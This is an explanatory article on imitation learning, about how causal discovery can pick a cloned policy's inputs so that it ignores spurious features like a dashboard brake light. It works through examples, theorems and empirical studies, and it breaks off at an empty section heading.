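# Using causal discovery to choose the inputs of an imitation policy learned from fixed demonstrations

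## Why do copied policies fail when the environment changes?

Imitation learning trains a policy to act as an expert did, without giving it the reward the expert was pursuing. A policy is a rule that maps an observation to an action, or to probabilities of actions. For example, a driving policy might map a camera image to a steering angle. The expert may be a human driver, a person guiding a robot arm by hand, or another program. Imitation learning is attractive when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. Driving is one such task, because nobody has a satisfactory formula for good driving, but many people can drive and recording them is inexpensive.

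The simplest version is behavior cloning, which *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, describes as fitting the actions in existing demonstrations. Each recorded moment supplies a pair, an observation $o_i$ and the expert's action $a_i$. From $N$ such pairs, behavior cloning looks for the policy $\pi$ that minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_i \mid o_i),$$

which is the policy under which the expert's recorded actions are most probable. This is ordinary supervised learning, no different in kind from training a classifier to label photographs. The formula has no term for what happens after the action.

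Often the learner has only a fixed set of demonstrations, collected in advance, and can neither question the expert nor try out actions in the environment. *DIGIC* (Chen, Liang and Lin, 2024) calls this the strict batch setting. A hospital, for example, may hold years of records of what its doctors did. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) points out that a physician has to work out the effects of drugs without unethical experiments on patients, and the same restriction applies to a half-trained policy. In driving, a partly trained learner will get itself into dangerous positions, and nobody can reasonably put a human driver into those positions just to record the response.

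### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known account of how cloning goes wrong, a thought experiment about driving. The tests in the paper were simpler imitations of it. Two neural networks with the same architecture learn to drive. Model A gets an image of the windshield and the dashboard, which has an indicator that lights up as soon as the driver presses the brake. Model B gets the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training error, but on the road B drives well and A does not, because A has learned to brake only when the indicator is on.

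Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the expert brakes in ten separate spells. In almost every frame, the expert does the same thing as in the previous frame, and the brake indicator shows that previous action. A policy that copies the indicator is wrong only on the first frame of each spell and the first frame after it. It therefore makes 20 errors and reaches 98% accuracy without using any information about the road. When the policy drives the car, the indicator shows the policy's own last action instead of the expert's. The brake starts off, so the indicator stays dark and the policy never brakes.

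Testing on held-out recordings does not expose the fault, because the expert was driving in those too and the indicator predicts just as well there. Extra information can therefore make a policy worse by giving it an easier way to reach a low error that works only while the expert is driving.

De Haan and colleagues tested policies on five standard simulated tasks: MountainCar (a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. In one condition, the learner's input included the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a small symbol drawn on the game screen. In the other, random noise replaced the extra number, and the game screens were unaltered. Both conditions used the same architectures and demonstrations. All the policies got close to zero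 error on held-out expert data. Policies without the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies with it needed many more demonstrations to reach the same level, or never reached it. In Pong, the policy with the previous action predicted the expert better on held-out data but scored lower when it played.

The previous action is a spurious feature here, meaning that it correlates with the expert's action but the expert did not use it to decide. It is hard to spot by correlation alone. In MountainCar, the previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about the next action, while the two variables the expert used carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits. Ranking the inputs by predictive strength would therefore put the previous action above one of the two causes.

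Evidence from more realistic driving supports the same conclusion, though a little less strongly. De Haan and colleagues reprint Wang and colleagues' results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compare a policy that received the car's recent path with one that did not. The policy with the history predicted held-out driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it drove little more than half as far, needed 2.94 interventions against 1.30, and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision counts vary a lot, and the experiment was not designed to isolate the cause.

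Robot policies of 2025 and 2026 still fail in the same way. *BPP* (2026), a paper on robot imitation, lists several findings that adding past observations hurts performance. More data does not reliably help either. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained simulated robot arms on an endless stream of fresh demonstrations, which ruled out overfitting. The policies that received past states again fitted the data better and could perform worse. Park and Levine do not claim to know why. One possible explanation is that the policies copy the previous action. The other is that a policy with more inputs has more ways to encounter unfamiliar input. In the noise condition of the 2019 tests, both policies had the same number of inputs, but only one failed. This is some evidence against the second explanation, at least for MountainCar and Hopper, but it doesn't settle the matter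 for robot arms.

### Two kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a policy was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can arise in two separate ways, and the brake light example illustrates only one.

In the brake-light case, the environment stays the same, but the learner's own actions change the situations it encounters. We call this drift. When a cloned driver makes a small steering error, the car ends up slightly off the line the expert would have held. The recordings contain little data about that position, so the next error is larger. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a paper on learning to drive from fixed recordings, describes this compounding of errors as a standing problem in the field. Spurious features make it worse, sometimes drastically.

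In an unusually clear example from November 2026, *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) cloned an expert flying a simulated drone through computer-generated forests, using about 5.5 million frames. The policy's median velocity error on held-out expert frames was 0.02 m/s, but it failed all 60 test missions. One of its inputs was its own last command, which the policy had learned to repeat. Replacing that command with one from another frame changed the output by 0.85 m/s, while replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01 m/s. Removing the last command did not fix the failure, because the policy then copied the measured velocity, which carries much the same information. So removing one suspicious input by hand may only make the policy rely on another.

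The environment itself can also change while the expert's way of deciding stays the same. A policy may learn in one city and then drive in another, or learn from one hospital's records and then advise a different hospital. Each version of the environment is a domain. Trouble can start without any error by the learner, when a feature that went along with the right action in the old domain stops doing so in the new one.

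Current robot policies can follow the camera viewpoint instead of the instruction if each instruction was always recorded from the same viewpoint. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a large robot policy called π0 on two sets of recordings, one pairing the first instruction with viewpoint A and the other pairing the second instruction with viewpoint B. When given the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a similar swap in simulation in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. Their baseline policy never completed the task it was given, and it scored 0.73 (lower is better) for doing the task previously paired with that viewpoint. That score matters more than the failure to complete the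 given task, because a robot that was merely confused by the camera angle would fumble, whereas this one competently did the wrong task.

Clutter can also make a copied policy fail. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on two pick-and-place tasks in uncluttered scenes, where it succeeded 98.5% and 99.7% of the time. Success fell to 39.5% and 14.0% when the table also held look-alike objects and containers. Most of the drop came from choosing the wrong item. In one test with distractors of the target's color, the robot grasped the right object only 39.2% of the time, but it lifted the object in 93.8% of those cases.

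Choosing a policy's inputs by causal discovery mainly helps with changes of environment. It should also reduce drift to the extent that spurious features cause it, and the 2019 results suggest that they can cause much of it. But either problem can occur without the other, since a policy with exactly the right inputs can still make small steering errors that take it off the expert's path, and a policy that stays on the path in the city where it was trained can fail in a new one.

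### A traffic light and a billboard

Chen and colleagues illustrate their idea with a driver who stops at red lights in any city. With a billboard added to the scene, the example is still small enough to work through by hand.

A driver approaches one junction 1,000 times. Behind the traffic light stands a large electronic billboard, wired to the signal so that its background usually matches the color of the light. The driver watches the light and ignores the billboard. With invented numbers, the recordings look like this:

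| Traffic light | Billboard | Approaches | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | 450 | 432 (96%) |
| red | green | 50 | 48 (96%) |
| green | red | 50 | 2 (4%) |
| green | green | 450 | 18 (4%) |

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects. This one has two arrows, both starting at the light:

$$\text{billboard} \leftarrow \text{traffic light} \rightarrow \text{braking}$$

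A direct cause of the action is a variable that appears in the expert's decision rule. Suppose the rule is $A = f(L, U)$, where $A$ is braking, $L$ is the light and $U$ is chance, such as a moment's inattention. The rule includes $L$ but not the billboard, $B$, so the diagram has an arrow into braking from the light but not from the billboard. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the diagram. If someone also recorded the timer inside the signal box, the timer would be an indirect cause of braking, because it affects braking only through the light.

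The billboard still predicts braking very well. The driver brakes on 434 of the 500 approaches with a red billboard (86.8%) and on 66 of the 500 with a green one (13.2%). What separates it from the light is what happens under an intervention, meaning that someone sets a variable from outside and so overrides whatever normally determines it. Suppose a prankster hangs a red sheet over the billboard for good. The driver goes on watching the light, which is red half the time, and brakes on 50% of approaches. In the usual notation,

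$$P(A=\text{brake} \mid B=\text{red}) = 0.868, \qquad P(A=\text{brake} \mid do(B=\text{red})) = 0.5.$$

Bareinboim and colleagues call the left-hand kind of question seeing and the right-hand kind doing. Both kinds have the same answer for the light, since the driver brakes 96% of the time when it is forced to red, as in the recordings. De Haan and colleagues draw the same distinction using the dashboard indicator, where switching it on or off would not change the expert's braking.

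The whole method relies on conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if they carry no information about each other once the third is known. When the light is red, the driver brakes 96% of the time whether the billboard is red or green. When the light is green, the driver brakes 4% of the time with either billboard color. Braking is therefore independent of the billboard given the light, or $P(A \mid L, B) = P(A \mid L)$. But braking still depends on the light when the billboard is known. Among approaches with a red billboard, the driver brakes 96% of the time if the light is red and 4% if it is green.

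Given both features, unlimited data and a perfect fit, cloning would learn to use the light and ignore the billboard, because that gives the best prediction. Real training falls short of those conditions. The billboard fails to match the light on only 100 of the 1,000 approaches, and it is much bigger. If the wiring were flawless, the two would always match, and no amount of recording would separate them by prediction alone. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) defines a shortcut as a predictive correlation that is easier to learn than the intended rule, and adds that more data helps only if it brings in the relevant variation. Xing and colleagues found shortcuts in policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes. They explain that each part of the collection has its own look and its own tasks, so a policy can use the look to predict the task.

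Suppose a clone has learned to brake exactly when the billboard is red. It agrees with the driver on 868 of the 1,000 recorded approaches, while a rule based on the light agrees on 960. In a second city, the billboard isn't wired to anything and is red half the time, regardless of the light. There, the billboard rule agrees with the driver on only 50% of approaches, while the light rule still agrees on 96%.

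### Find the causes, then clone

Chen and colleagues propose two steps. The first is causal discovery, which means inferring all or part of a causal graph from data. Their method needs only the small part of the graph that shows which features have an arrow into the expert's action. The second step is behavior cloning with only those features as inputs. In their implementation, the first step produces a mask, and multiplying the observation by it sets every other feature to zero before the policy network receives it. At the junction, the first step should keep the light and discard the billboard, and the policy should then learn to brake 96% of the time on red and 4% on green.

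Chen and colleagues' method is attractive because it needs only fixed recordings from a single domain. De Haan and colleagues looked for the causes by intervention, either running candidate policies in the environment or querying the expert, and fixed demonstrations allow neither. Other methods compare recordings from several domains and keep whatever stays constant, so they would need recordings from at least one more city where the billboard behaves differently. At the junction, recordings from one domain are enough, because the two 96% rows already show that the driver ignores the billboard, as the prankster's red sheet would have shown.

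## Why should a policy that uses only direct causes keep matching the expert?

If the driver at the junction responds only to the traffic light, a policy that takes only the light as input should do what the driver would do in any city. Chen and colleagues state this intuition as a theorem and give a short proof. It is less clear how often the proof's assumptions hold, and how much the theorem adds to ordinary cloning.

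### What the policy has to match

Chen and colleagues describe an environment by a structural causal model, a list of functions that each produce one variable from its direct causes and some chance. For the junction, the list might be

$$L = f_L(U_L),\quad B = f_B(L, U_B),\quad A = f_A(L, U_A),\quad Y = f_Y(L, A, U_Y),$$

where $L$ is the light, $B$ the billboard, $A$ the driver's action and each $U$ a source of chance. $Y$ is the outcome of interest, say whether the car crosses the junction safely. A new domain has the same list with some of the functions replaced. Disconnecting the billboard from the signal replaces $f_B$ and leaves the other three alone. Bareinboim and colleagues call such functions autonomous mechanisms.

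Let $\mathbb{M}$ be the set of domains the policy might meet, and $\pi_E$ the expert's policy. Chen and colleagues call a policy $\pi$ domain generalizable if, for every domain $M$ in $\mathbb{M}$,

$$P_M(Y \mid do(\pi)) = P_M(Y \mid do(\pi_E)).$$

Here $do(\pi)$ means that $\pi$ chooses the actions in that domain. If the expert would cross safely on 97% of approaches in the second city, the policy must do the same. The two distributions have to be equal, so a policy with the expert's average score but more frequent crashes would not match the expert.

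The policy is judged against this expert's old rule applied in the new domain, regardless of how local drivers behave or how one ought to drive there. An expert who learned to drive in Paris and keeps to the right in London sets a dangerous standard, and a policy that also drives into oncoming traffic would meet it perfectly.

### Two assumptions

Chen and colleagues assume that every new domain comes from the original one by an intervention on observable variables other than the action and the outcome. Under this assumption, another city can control its billboards differently or keep its lights red for longer, but it cannot change how the expert decides or how braking leads to a safe crossing. Requiring the outcome mechanism to stay fixed is stricter than necessary, because a change in it would affect the expert and the policy equally. For example, the same braking works less well on an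 icy road, whichever of them is driving.

They also assume coverage of the direct causes, written $X$ here. Any values of $X$ that occur in a new domain must have occurred in the original one:

$$\text{supp}\,P_M(X) \subseteq \text{supp}\,P_{M_0}(X),$$

where $M_0$ is the original domain and the support of a distribution is the set of values that can occur under it. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier work on imitation assumed coverage of all the features, which is a much heavier demand. Suppose the expert decides by two yes-or-no features and the recording holds ten others. Covering everything could mean 4,096 combinations, while covering the causes means four.

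The demonstrations have to cover the combinations of causes that the policy will meet. If the driver looks at the light and at whether a pedestrian is waiting, but the recordings show pedestrians only at red lights, they don't show what the driver would do with a pedestrian waiting at a green light. The assumption would fail outright in a city with flashing amber lights if the recordings contain none.

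### The theorem and its proof

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, cloning from the direct causes $X$ would produce the policy $\pi(A \mid X) = P_{M_0}(A \mid X)$. By Theorem 1, this policy is domain generalizable if the two assumptions hold and the recorded features include all of $X$. The proof has four steps.

1. Cloning recovers the expert's rule. The expert acts by $A = f_A(X, U_A)$, where the chance term $U_A$ is independent of everything else in the scene. The expert's probability of taking action $a$ at $x$ is therefore $\pi_E(a \mid x) = P(f_A(x, U_A) = a)$. Because $X$ carries no information about $U_A$, the recorded frequencies equal these probabilities, so $P_{M_0}(a \mid x) = \pi_E(a \mid x)$ for every $x$ that occurs in the recordings.

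2. The rule stays the same in the new domain. The intervention replaced some other functions, and left $f_A$ and $U_A$ as they were.

3. The clone has learned the rule wherever it will need it. By coverage, every $x$ that can occur in $M$ also occurred in $M_0$, so $\pi(a \mid x) = \pi_E(a \mid x)$ for all of them.

4. The same rule gives the same outcomes. Let $w$ stand for everything that is settled before the action, including $x$. Then

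$$P_M(y \mid do(\pi)) = \sum_{w}\sum_{a} P_M(w)\,\pi(a \mid x)\,P_M(y \mid w, a).$$

The expert's formula is the same except that its middle term is $\pi_E(a \mid x)$. The middle terms are equal by the first three steps, so the outcome distributions are equal too.

A drive involves many decisions, and the argument applies to each in turn. If the policy's first actions have the same distribution as the expert's, so do the situations that follow, and therefore so do the second actions.

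The proof doesn't use faithfulness, which Chen and colleagues need earlier to find $X$ from the data. It does assume that the recording is complete. If the driver also reacts to sirens and the recording has no sound, the siren becomes part of $U_A$. Other cars also react to sirens, so $U_A$ is no longer independent of the rest of the scene, and the proof's first step fails.

In practice, the extension to many decisions is fragile because no real clone matches the expert exactly. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) restates a known bound. A policy that errs in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the expert's situations can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ errors over $T$ decisions, because errors compound. At one error per 1,000 decisions, a drive of 100 decisions could include up to 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

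Correct inputs do not stop a clone from drifting away from the demonstrations. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) trained clones to control simulated robots in mazes, using inputs chosen from a known causal graph. The clones reached 88.9% of the expert's performance in a medium maze that takes about 300 steps, 71.2% in a large one that takes about 700, and 30.8% in one that takes more than 1,000, although the last test also used a humanoid robot instead of a four-legged one. Tagor and colleagues blame small errors that carried the robot off the recorded paths. The theorem therefore covers changes of environment, but it covers drift only if the clone makes no errors.

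### The junction with numbers

Take the junction again with slightly rounder numbers. The light is red half the time, the expert brakes with probability 0.95 at red and 0.05 at green, and the billboard matches the light on 90% of approaches. A policy that reads only the billboard learns to brake at a red billboard with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86,$$

and at a green billboard with probability 0.14. At a red light in its home city, the billboard is red 90% of the time, so the policy brakes with probability

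$$0.9 \times 0.86 + 0.1 \times 0.14 = 0.788.$$

In a city where the billboard is random, the figure falls to $0.5 \times 0.86 + 0.5 \times 0.14 = 0.5$. The table adds a third city, where the billboard is wired backwards, so it matches only 10% of the time.

| Braking at a red light | Home city | Random billboard | Reversed billboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Policy that reads the light | 95% | 95% | 95% |
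| Policy that reads the billboard | 79% | 50% | 21% |

The expert runs one red light in twenty. The billboard policy runs about one in five in its home city and one in two in the random city. Its overall braking rate is 50% in all three cities, the same as the expert's, so the braking rate alone would not reveal the difference.

### What selection adds to ordinary cloning

The billboard policy is an easy target, since few people would hide the light from a policy on purpose. The realistic alternative is to give the policy both features and let training sort them out. With enough data it would. Once $X$ is known, only $U_A$ is left to influence the action, and features fixed before the action carry no information about $U_A$. Hence

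$$P(A \mid \text{all features}) = P(A \mid X).$$

Spencer and colleagues use this point to dispute the causal explanation of the brake-light problem. They write that behavior cloning finds the right policy when all variables are observed, data is unlimited and every situation occurs in the recordings. They attribute the failures to limited data or to a model that cannot represent the expert. They also found that plain behavior cloning did very well on the benchmarks then in common use, which suggests that those benchmarks were too easy to show the problem.

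The mathematical argument is correct, so causal selection can help only when the demonstrations are too few or too similar, or when the network fits them imperfectly.

Suppose the billboard matches the light on every recorded approach. The recordings then hold only two combinations, both red and both green. Write $L$ and $B$ as 1 for red and 0 for green, and let the policy brake with probability

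$$0.05 + c_L L + c_B B.$$

Every choice of weights with $c_L + c_B = 0.9$ fits the recordings perfectly. In the city with the random billboard, however, a policy with all the weight on the light brakes at 95% of red lights, one with all the weight on the billboard brakes at 50%, and one that splits the weight evenly brakes at 72.5%.

Which of these policies training produces depends on factors unrelated to the expert. Many training methods favor small coefficients, which here produces the even split. If the billboard is so large in the image that it enters the formula as 3 instead of 1, the smallest coefficients that fit are $c_L = 0.09$ and $c_B = 0.27$, so the billboard contributes 0.81 to the braking probability and the light 0.09. This policy stops at only 14% of red lights when the billboard is green. For a policy that receives only the light, just one coefficient fits, and the policy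 brakes at 95% of red lights.

Causal discovery cannot separate two features that always match either, so someone must already know which one is the cause. The perfect match shows how much knowing the causes helps, but not whether we can find them from the data.

Causal discovery from data is most likely to help when mismatches are rare but do occur. Suppose the billboard matches the light on 99% of 1,000 approaches. About five of the ten mismatches would then have a red light and a green billboard. If a policy learned how to act in that combination from those five approaches alone, there would be a 23% chance that the driver failed to brake on at least one of them, which would put the estimated braking rate at 80% or lower. Removing the billboard from the input pools the five approaches with the other 495 that have a red light, and the estimate is then typically within about one percentage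 point of the driver's true rate of 95%.

Choosing between the two features takes far less data than learning what to do in each combination. If the driver follows the light in nine of the ten mismatches, the data is about 17 billion times more probable under a rule based on the light than under the same rule based on the billboard. Ruling out that the billboard also has a small influence would take many more mismatches.

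### Do causal features transfer better in practice?

Many researchers believe a broader claim than Theorem 1, that any model trained on the causes of its target will transfer better to new domains. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They used 16 prediction tasks, each with a natural division into domains, on tables of personal data covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

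Nastl and Hardt sorted the features for each task by hand, using published research. "Causal" features almost certainly influence the target, and the target hardly influences them. The wider "arguably causal" set adds plausible causes and features that may both influence the target and be influenced by it. For diabetes, the causal set was education, past smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal set added obesity and diet. They classed high blood pressure as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes causes it. They then trained about 42,000 models on the different sets.

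Within error bars, the models with all features had the best accuracy on all 16 tasks, in both the original domains and new ones. The wider causal set also beat the narrow one on all 16. On seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less from old to new domains with all features than with causal features. The drop was smaller with causal features on only one task, predicting hospital deaths, where the causal model predicted the majority answer for everyone. On the five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains.

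Automatic causal discovery did no better. The PC algorithm, a classic method based on conditional independence tests, selected causes on only 4 of 14 tasks. For unemployment, it selected the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which Nastl and Hardt regard as a consequence of unemployment.

I would not lean on the narrow causal set too heavily, — no competent modeler would expect five features to match thousands.

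For hospital deaths, the narrow set held 5 of the 7,491 available features. On seven of the 16 tasks, models with the causal features mostly predicted the most common answer. These models largely ignored their inputs, so we can learn little from their results about whether causal relationships transfer.

The wider set makes for a fairer comparison, and there the gap almost closes. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, reran the comparison on benchmark tables of the same kind, with these average accuracies in new domains:

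| Training method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.92% | 76.72% | 77.00% |
| Plain neural network | 69.70% | 73.84% | 73.29% |
| Group DRO (guards the worst-off group) | 69.61% | 73.49% | 72.28% |
| IRM (seeks stable relationships) | 61.21% | 62.96% | 64.89% |
| VREx (evens out errors across domains) | 56.62% | 63.53% | 63.06% |

The arguably causal features come out slightly ahead for three of the five methods, but XGBoost with all features has the best single result, by 0.28 points. The evidence against the narrow set is strong. The wider set roughly ties with using all features, which also counts against the belief that causal features transfer better.

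### How both results can be true

Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theory. Under the theory, a model based on all the true causes has the smallest worst-case error when the other features may change without limit. This does not guarantee the smallest error in any particular new domain, and most new domains are far from the worst case.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, illustrate this with an artificial example in reply to Nastl and Hardt. They generate the target by

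$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf{r}$ holds the features they label non-causal, and $s$ is 1 in training. With $s$ still at 1 in the test, the model with all features wins. With $s$ at $-1$, the causal model wins. The crossing point is easy to find if the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The model with all features then has an extra error of $(1-s)^2\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert^2$, and the causal model has $s^2\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert^2$. The causal model wins only when $s$ is below one half, so the unstable relationship has to lose more than half its strength before dropping it pays.

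Other studies fit this pattern. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on privacy-preserving synthetic data, includes an artificial test in which the spurious relationships broke completely. Models with the causal features scored about 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5, and models with the most correlated features scored about 0.49. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), methods designed for robustness beat ordinary training significantly only when the spurious correlation was extreme. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for linear models, where causal knowledge helps mainly under large shifts.

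The most favorable recent result comes from *CAFE* (2026), a system that uses an estimated causal graph to guide the construction of new features. Under artificial shifts designed to leave the causal mechanisms intact, its accuracy fell about three to four times less than that of the strongest correlation-based methods. It also kept 91.4–95.2% of its performance on census data from other states and a later year. But *CAFE* does not restrict the model to direct causes, so these results support that restriction only indirectly.

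Unrecorded causes are the other main explanation. Machlanski and colleagues noticed that many of the features Nastl and Hardt had labeled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were the ones whose relationship with the target changed most between domains. The relationship between a target and its complete set of causes should not change between domains, so either the labels were wrong or other causes were missing from the tables. Reddy and colleagues also blame missing causes, specifically those that affect both the features and the target and that differ between domains. A state's economic policy might be one such cause in the food stamp task.

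When a cause is missing, a spurious feature can stand in for it. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, give a small example with a recorded cause $C_2$, an unrecorded cause $C_1$ and a stand-in $X'$:

$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad X' = C_1 - C_2 + \text{noise},$$

where the causes and the noise terms all have variance 1. The best prediction from $C_2$ alone has a mean squared error of 2, and adding $X'$ lowers it to 1.5. If the average of $C_1$ then moves by 4 in a new domain, the errors become 18 and 5.5, so the spurious feature prevents most of the damage. If instead $X'$ itself picks up extra noise with a standard deviation of 4, the model without it stays at 2 and the model with it rises to 5.5. No fixed choice of features is best for both shifts. Missing causes may also explain a result in *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and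 Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025), where a model trained on patients up to 75 did better on older patients when it received all variables than when it received only the causal ones.

All of these studies predict a target that the model cannot influence, and imitation differs in ways that mostly favor causal selection. High blood pressure helps to predict diabetes because diabetes causes it, but a model restricted to direct causes would discard it. In imitation, features recorded before the expert acts cannot be consequences of that action, so causal selection discards no useful predictors of this kind. The target is also more stable, because Chen and colleagues ask the policy to match the same expert everywhere, whereas incomes in a new state arise by that state's own mechanisms.

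Distribution shifts are also likely to be more severe in control than in tabular prediction. A driving policy controls its own brake indicator, so the nearly perfect relationship between the indicator and braking in the recordings becomes useless once the policy takes over. A diabetes model, by contrast, does not change anyone's blood pressure. The driving shift is much closer to the worst case than a shift from one state's census data to another's. Missing causes are as serious a problem as they are in tabular data, because the expert may well have acted on something that was not recorded, and a spurious feature may be the only input that carries information about it.

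## How does conditional independence reveal the direct causes?

Theorem 1 takes the direct causes as given. Someone still has to find them in the recordings, and data alone often cannot tell causes from effects. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, illustrate the difficulty with three small graphs:

$$X \to Z \to Y, \qquad X \leftarrow Z \to Y, \qquad X \leftarrow Z \leftarrow Y.$$

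In each of these graphs, $X$ and $Y$ are correlated but become independent given $Z$. No other independence holds, so we cannot tell from independence tests which graph produced the data, however much data we have. Graphs that share all their independences form a Markov equivalence class, and a method that relies on independence can only find the class.

Let $X$ be the billboard, $Z$ the traffic light and $Y$ braking. The 1,000 approaches fit all three graphs equally well. The light had already turned red when the driver pressed the pedal, which rules out the third graph, where braking changes the light. In one of the two remaining graphs the light controls the billboard, and in the other the billboard controls the light. Choosing the policy's inputs doesn't require knowing which is correct, because the light is the only direct cause of braking in both.

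Chen and colleagues base their method on this shortcut. The features come before the action, so any feature directly linked to the action must be a cause of it. The method therefore does not need to find the arrows among the features.

### The argument in steps

The direct causes make up the action's Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about the action. Let $O$ be all the recorded features and $X$ the direct causes. As before, the expert's action is $A = f_A(X, U_A)$.

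1. The other features add nothing once the direct causes are known, provided that $U_A$ is independent of $O$. This rules out hidden causes of the action that are correlated with the recorded features. It also rules out recorded effects of the action, because an effect such as a lit brake light carries information about the driver's moment of inattention.

2. A direct cause stays informative whatever other features are given. Its arrow runs straight into the action, with nothing in between to hold fixed, so the graph implies no independence between the two. To conclude that the data contains none either, the argument needs faithfulness, the assumption that every conditional independence in the data follows from the graph and none from coincidence or exact formulas.

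3. Any set that makes the remaining features uninformative must contain every direct cause. If it left one out, that cause would be independent of the action given the set, which contradicts the previous step. The direct causes are themselves such a set, so they are the smallest one.

4. They are also the action's neighbors in the moral graph, the undirected graph made by linking all parents of a common child and dropping the arrowheads. As *A Recursive Markov Boundary-Based Approach to Causal Structure Learning* (2020) states, a Markov boundary generally consists of a variable's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. An action with no recorded effects has only its causes as neighbors.

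A feature is therefore a direct cause of the action if and only if it still carries information about the action given all the other features.

Applied in this form, the criterion needs less than full faithfulness. Soleymani, Raj and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Feature Selection via Orthogonal Search*, study a target that depends linearly on its causes, with weight $\theta_j$ on feature $X_j$. They predict the target and $X_j$ from all the other features, $X_{-j}$, and multiply the two prediction errors. On average the product is

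$$\chi_j = \theta_j\, \mathbb{E}\big[(X_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j \mid X_{-j}])^2\big].$$

This is zero only if $\theta_j$ is zero or the other features determine $X_j$ exactly. The features may influence one another nonlinearly or in cycles, and they may share hidden causes, provided that no hidden cause affects the target. An unrecorded timer that drives both the traffic light and the billboard would therefore not be a problem here, though it would be for someone who wanted the whole causal graph.

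### A worked example with correlations

Suppose a driver steers back toward the middle of the lane. Let $X_3$ be the car's distance from the middle, $A$ the steering correction, and $X_1$ a noisy dashboard reading of the distance, which the driver ignores:

$$X_1 = X_3 + N_1, \qquad A = 2X_3 + N_A.$$

$X_3$ and the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. In the order $(X_3, X_1, A)$, the covariance matrix and its inverse are

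$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 2\\ 1 & 2 & 2\\ 2 & 2 & 5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Theta = \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & -1 & -2\\ -1 & 1 & 0\\ -2 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The dashboard reading and the steering have a correlation of $2/\sqrt{2 \times 5} = 0.63$, which would make the reading look like a useful input. But the inverse matrix has a zero for that pair. Its entries give the partial correlations, meaning the correlations between what is left of two variables after a linear regression on all the others:

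$$\rho_{jk \mid \text{rest}} = -\frac{\Theta_{jk}}{\sqrt{\Theta_{jj}\Theta_{kk}}}.$$

The partial correlation with steering is 0 for the reading and $2/\sqrt{6} = 0.82$ for the true distance. For jointly normal variables, zero partial correlation means conditional independence, so the reading is not a direct cause. We can also check this by hand, since subtracting what $X_3$ predicts leaves $N_1$ in the reading and $N_A$ in the steering, which are independent.

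The last row of the inverse also contains the driver's rule. Dividing its first two entries by the third and changing the sign gives 2 and 0, the weights the driver puts on the distance and the reading.

Normal distributions are not essential here. In *High-dimensional learning of linear causal networks via inverse covariance estimation*, Loh and Bühlmann (2013) derive the entries for any linear model with independent noise. If every variable comes after its causes in the ordering, $B_{jk}$ is the weight of $X_j$ in the equation for $X_k$, and $\sigma_k^2$ is the noise variance of $X_k$, then for $j<k$

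$$\Theta_{jk} = -\frac{B_{jk}}{\sigma_k^2} + \sum_{\ell > k} \frac{B_{j\ell}B_{k\ell}}{\sigma_\ell^2}.$$

The sum runs over variables that come later than $X_k$. The action comes last, so its sum is empty and its entry with a feature is zero exactly when the expert gives that feature no weight. The two parts of the formula can cancel in entries between two features. If the driver gave the dashboard reading a weight of 0.5, the entry for $X_3$ and $X_1$ would be $-1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 0$, even though one causes the other. Loh and Bühlmann have to assume that such cancellations do not happen because they want the whole moral graph, but the assumption is unnecessary for the action's row.

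In a finite recording the estimated entry is almost never exactly zero, so the method needs a statistical test. The usual one for partial correlations is Fisher's z. With $n$ recordings and $m$ features held fixed, it compares

$$\sqrt{n - m - 3}\;\,|\operatorname{artanh}(\hat\rho)|$$

with 1.96, for a false alarm rate of 5%. With 100 recordings and one feature held fixed, a partial correlation counts as evidence of a link once it exceeds about 0.20.

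### When the relationships are curved

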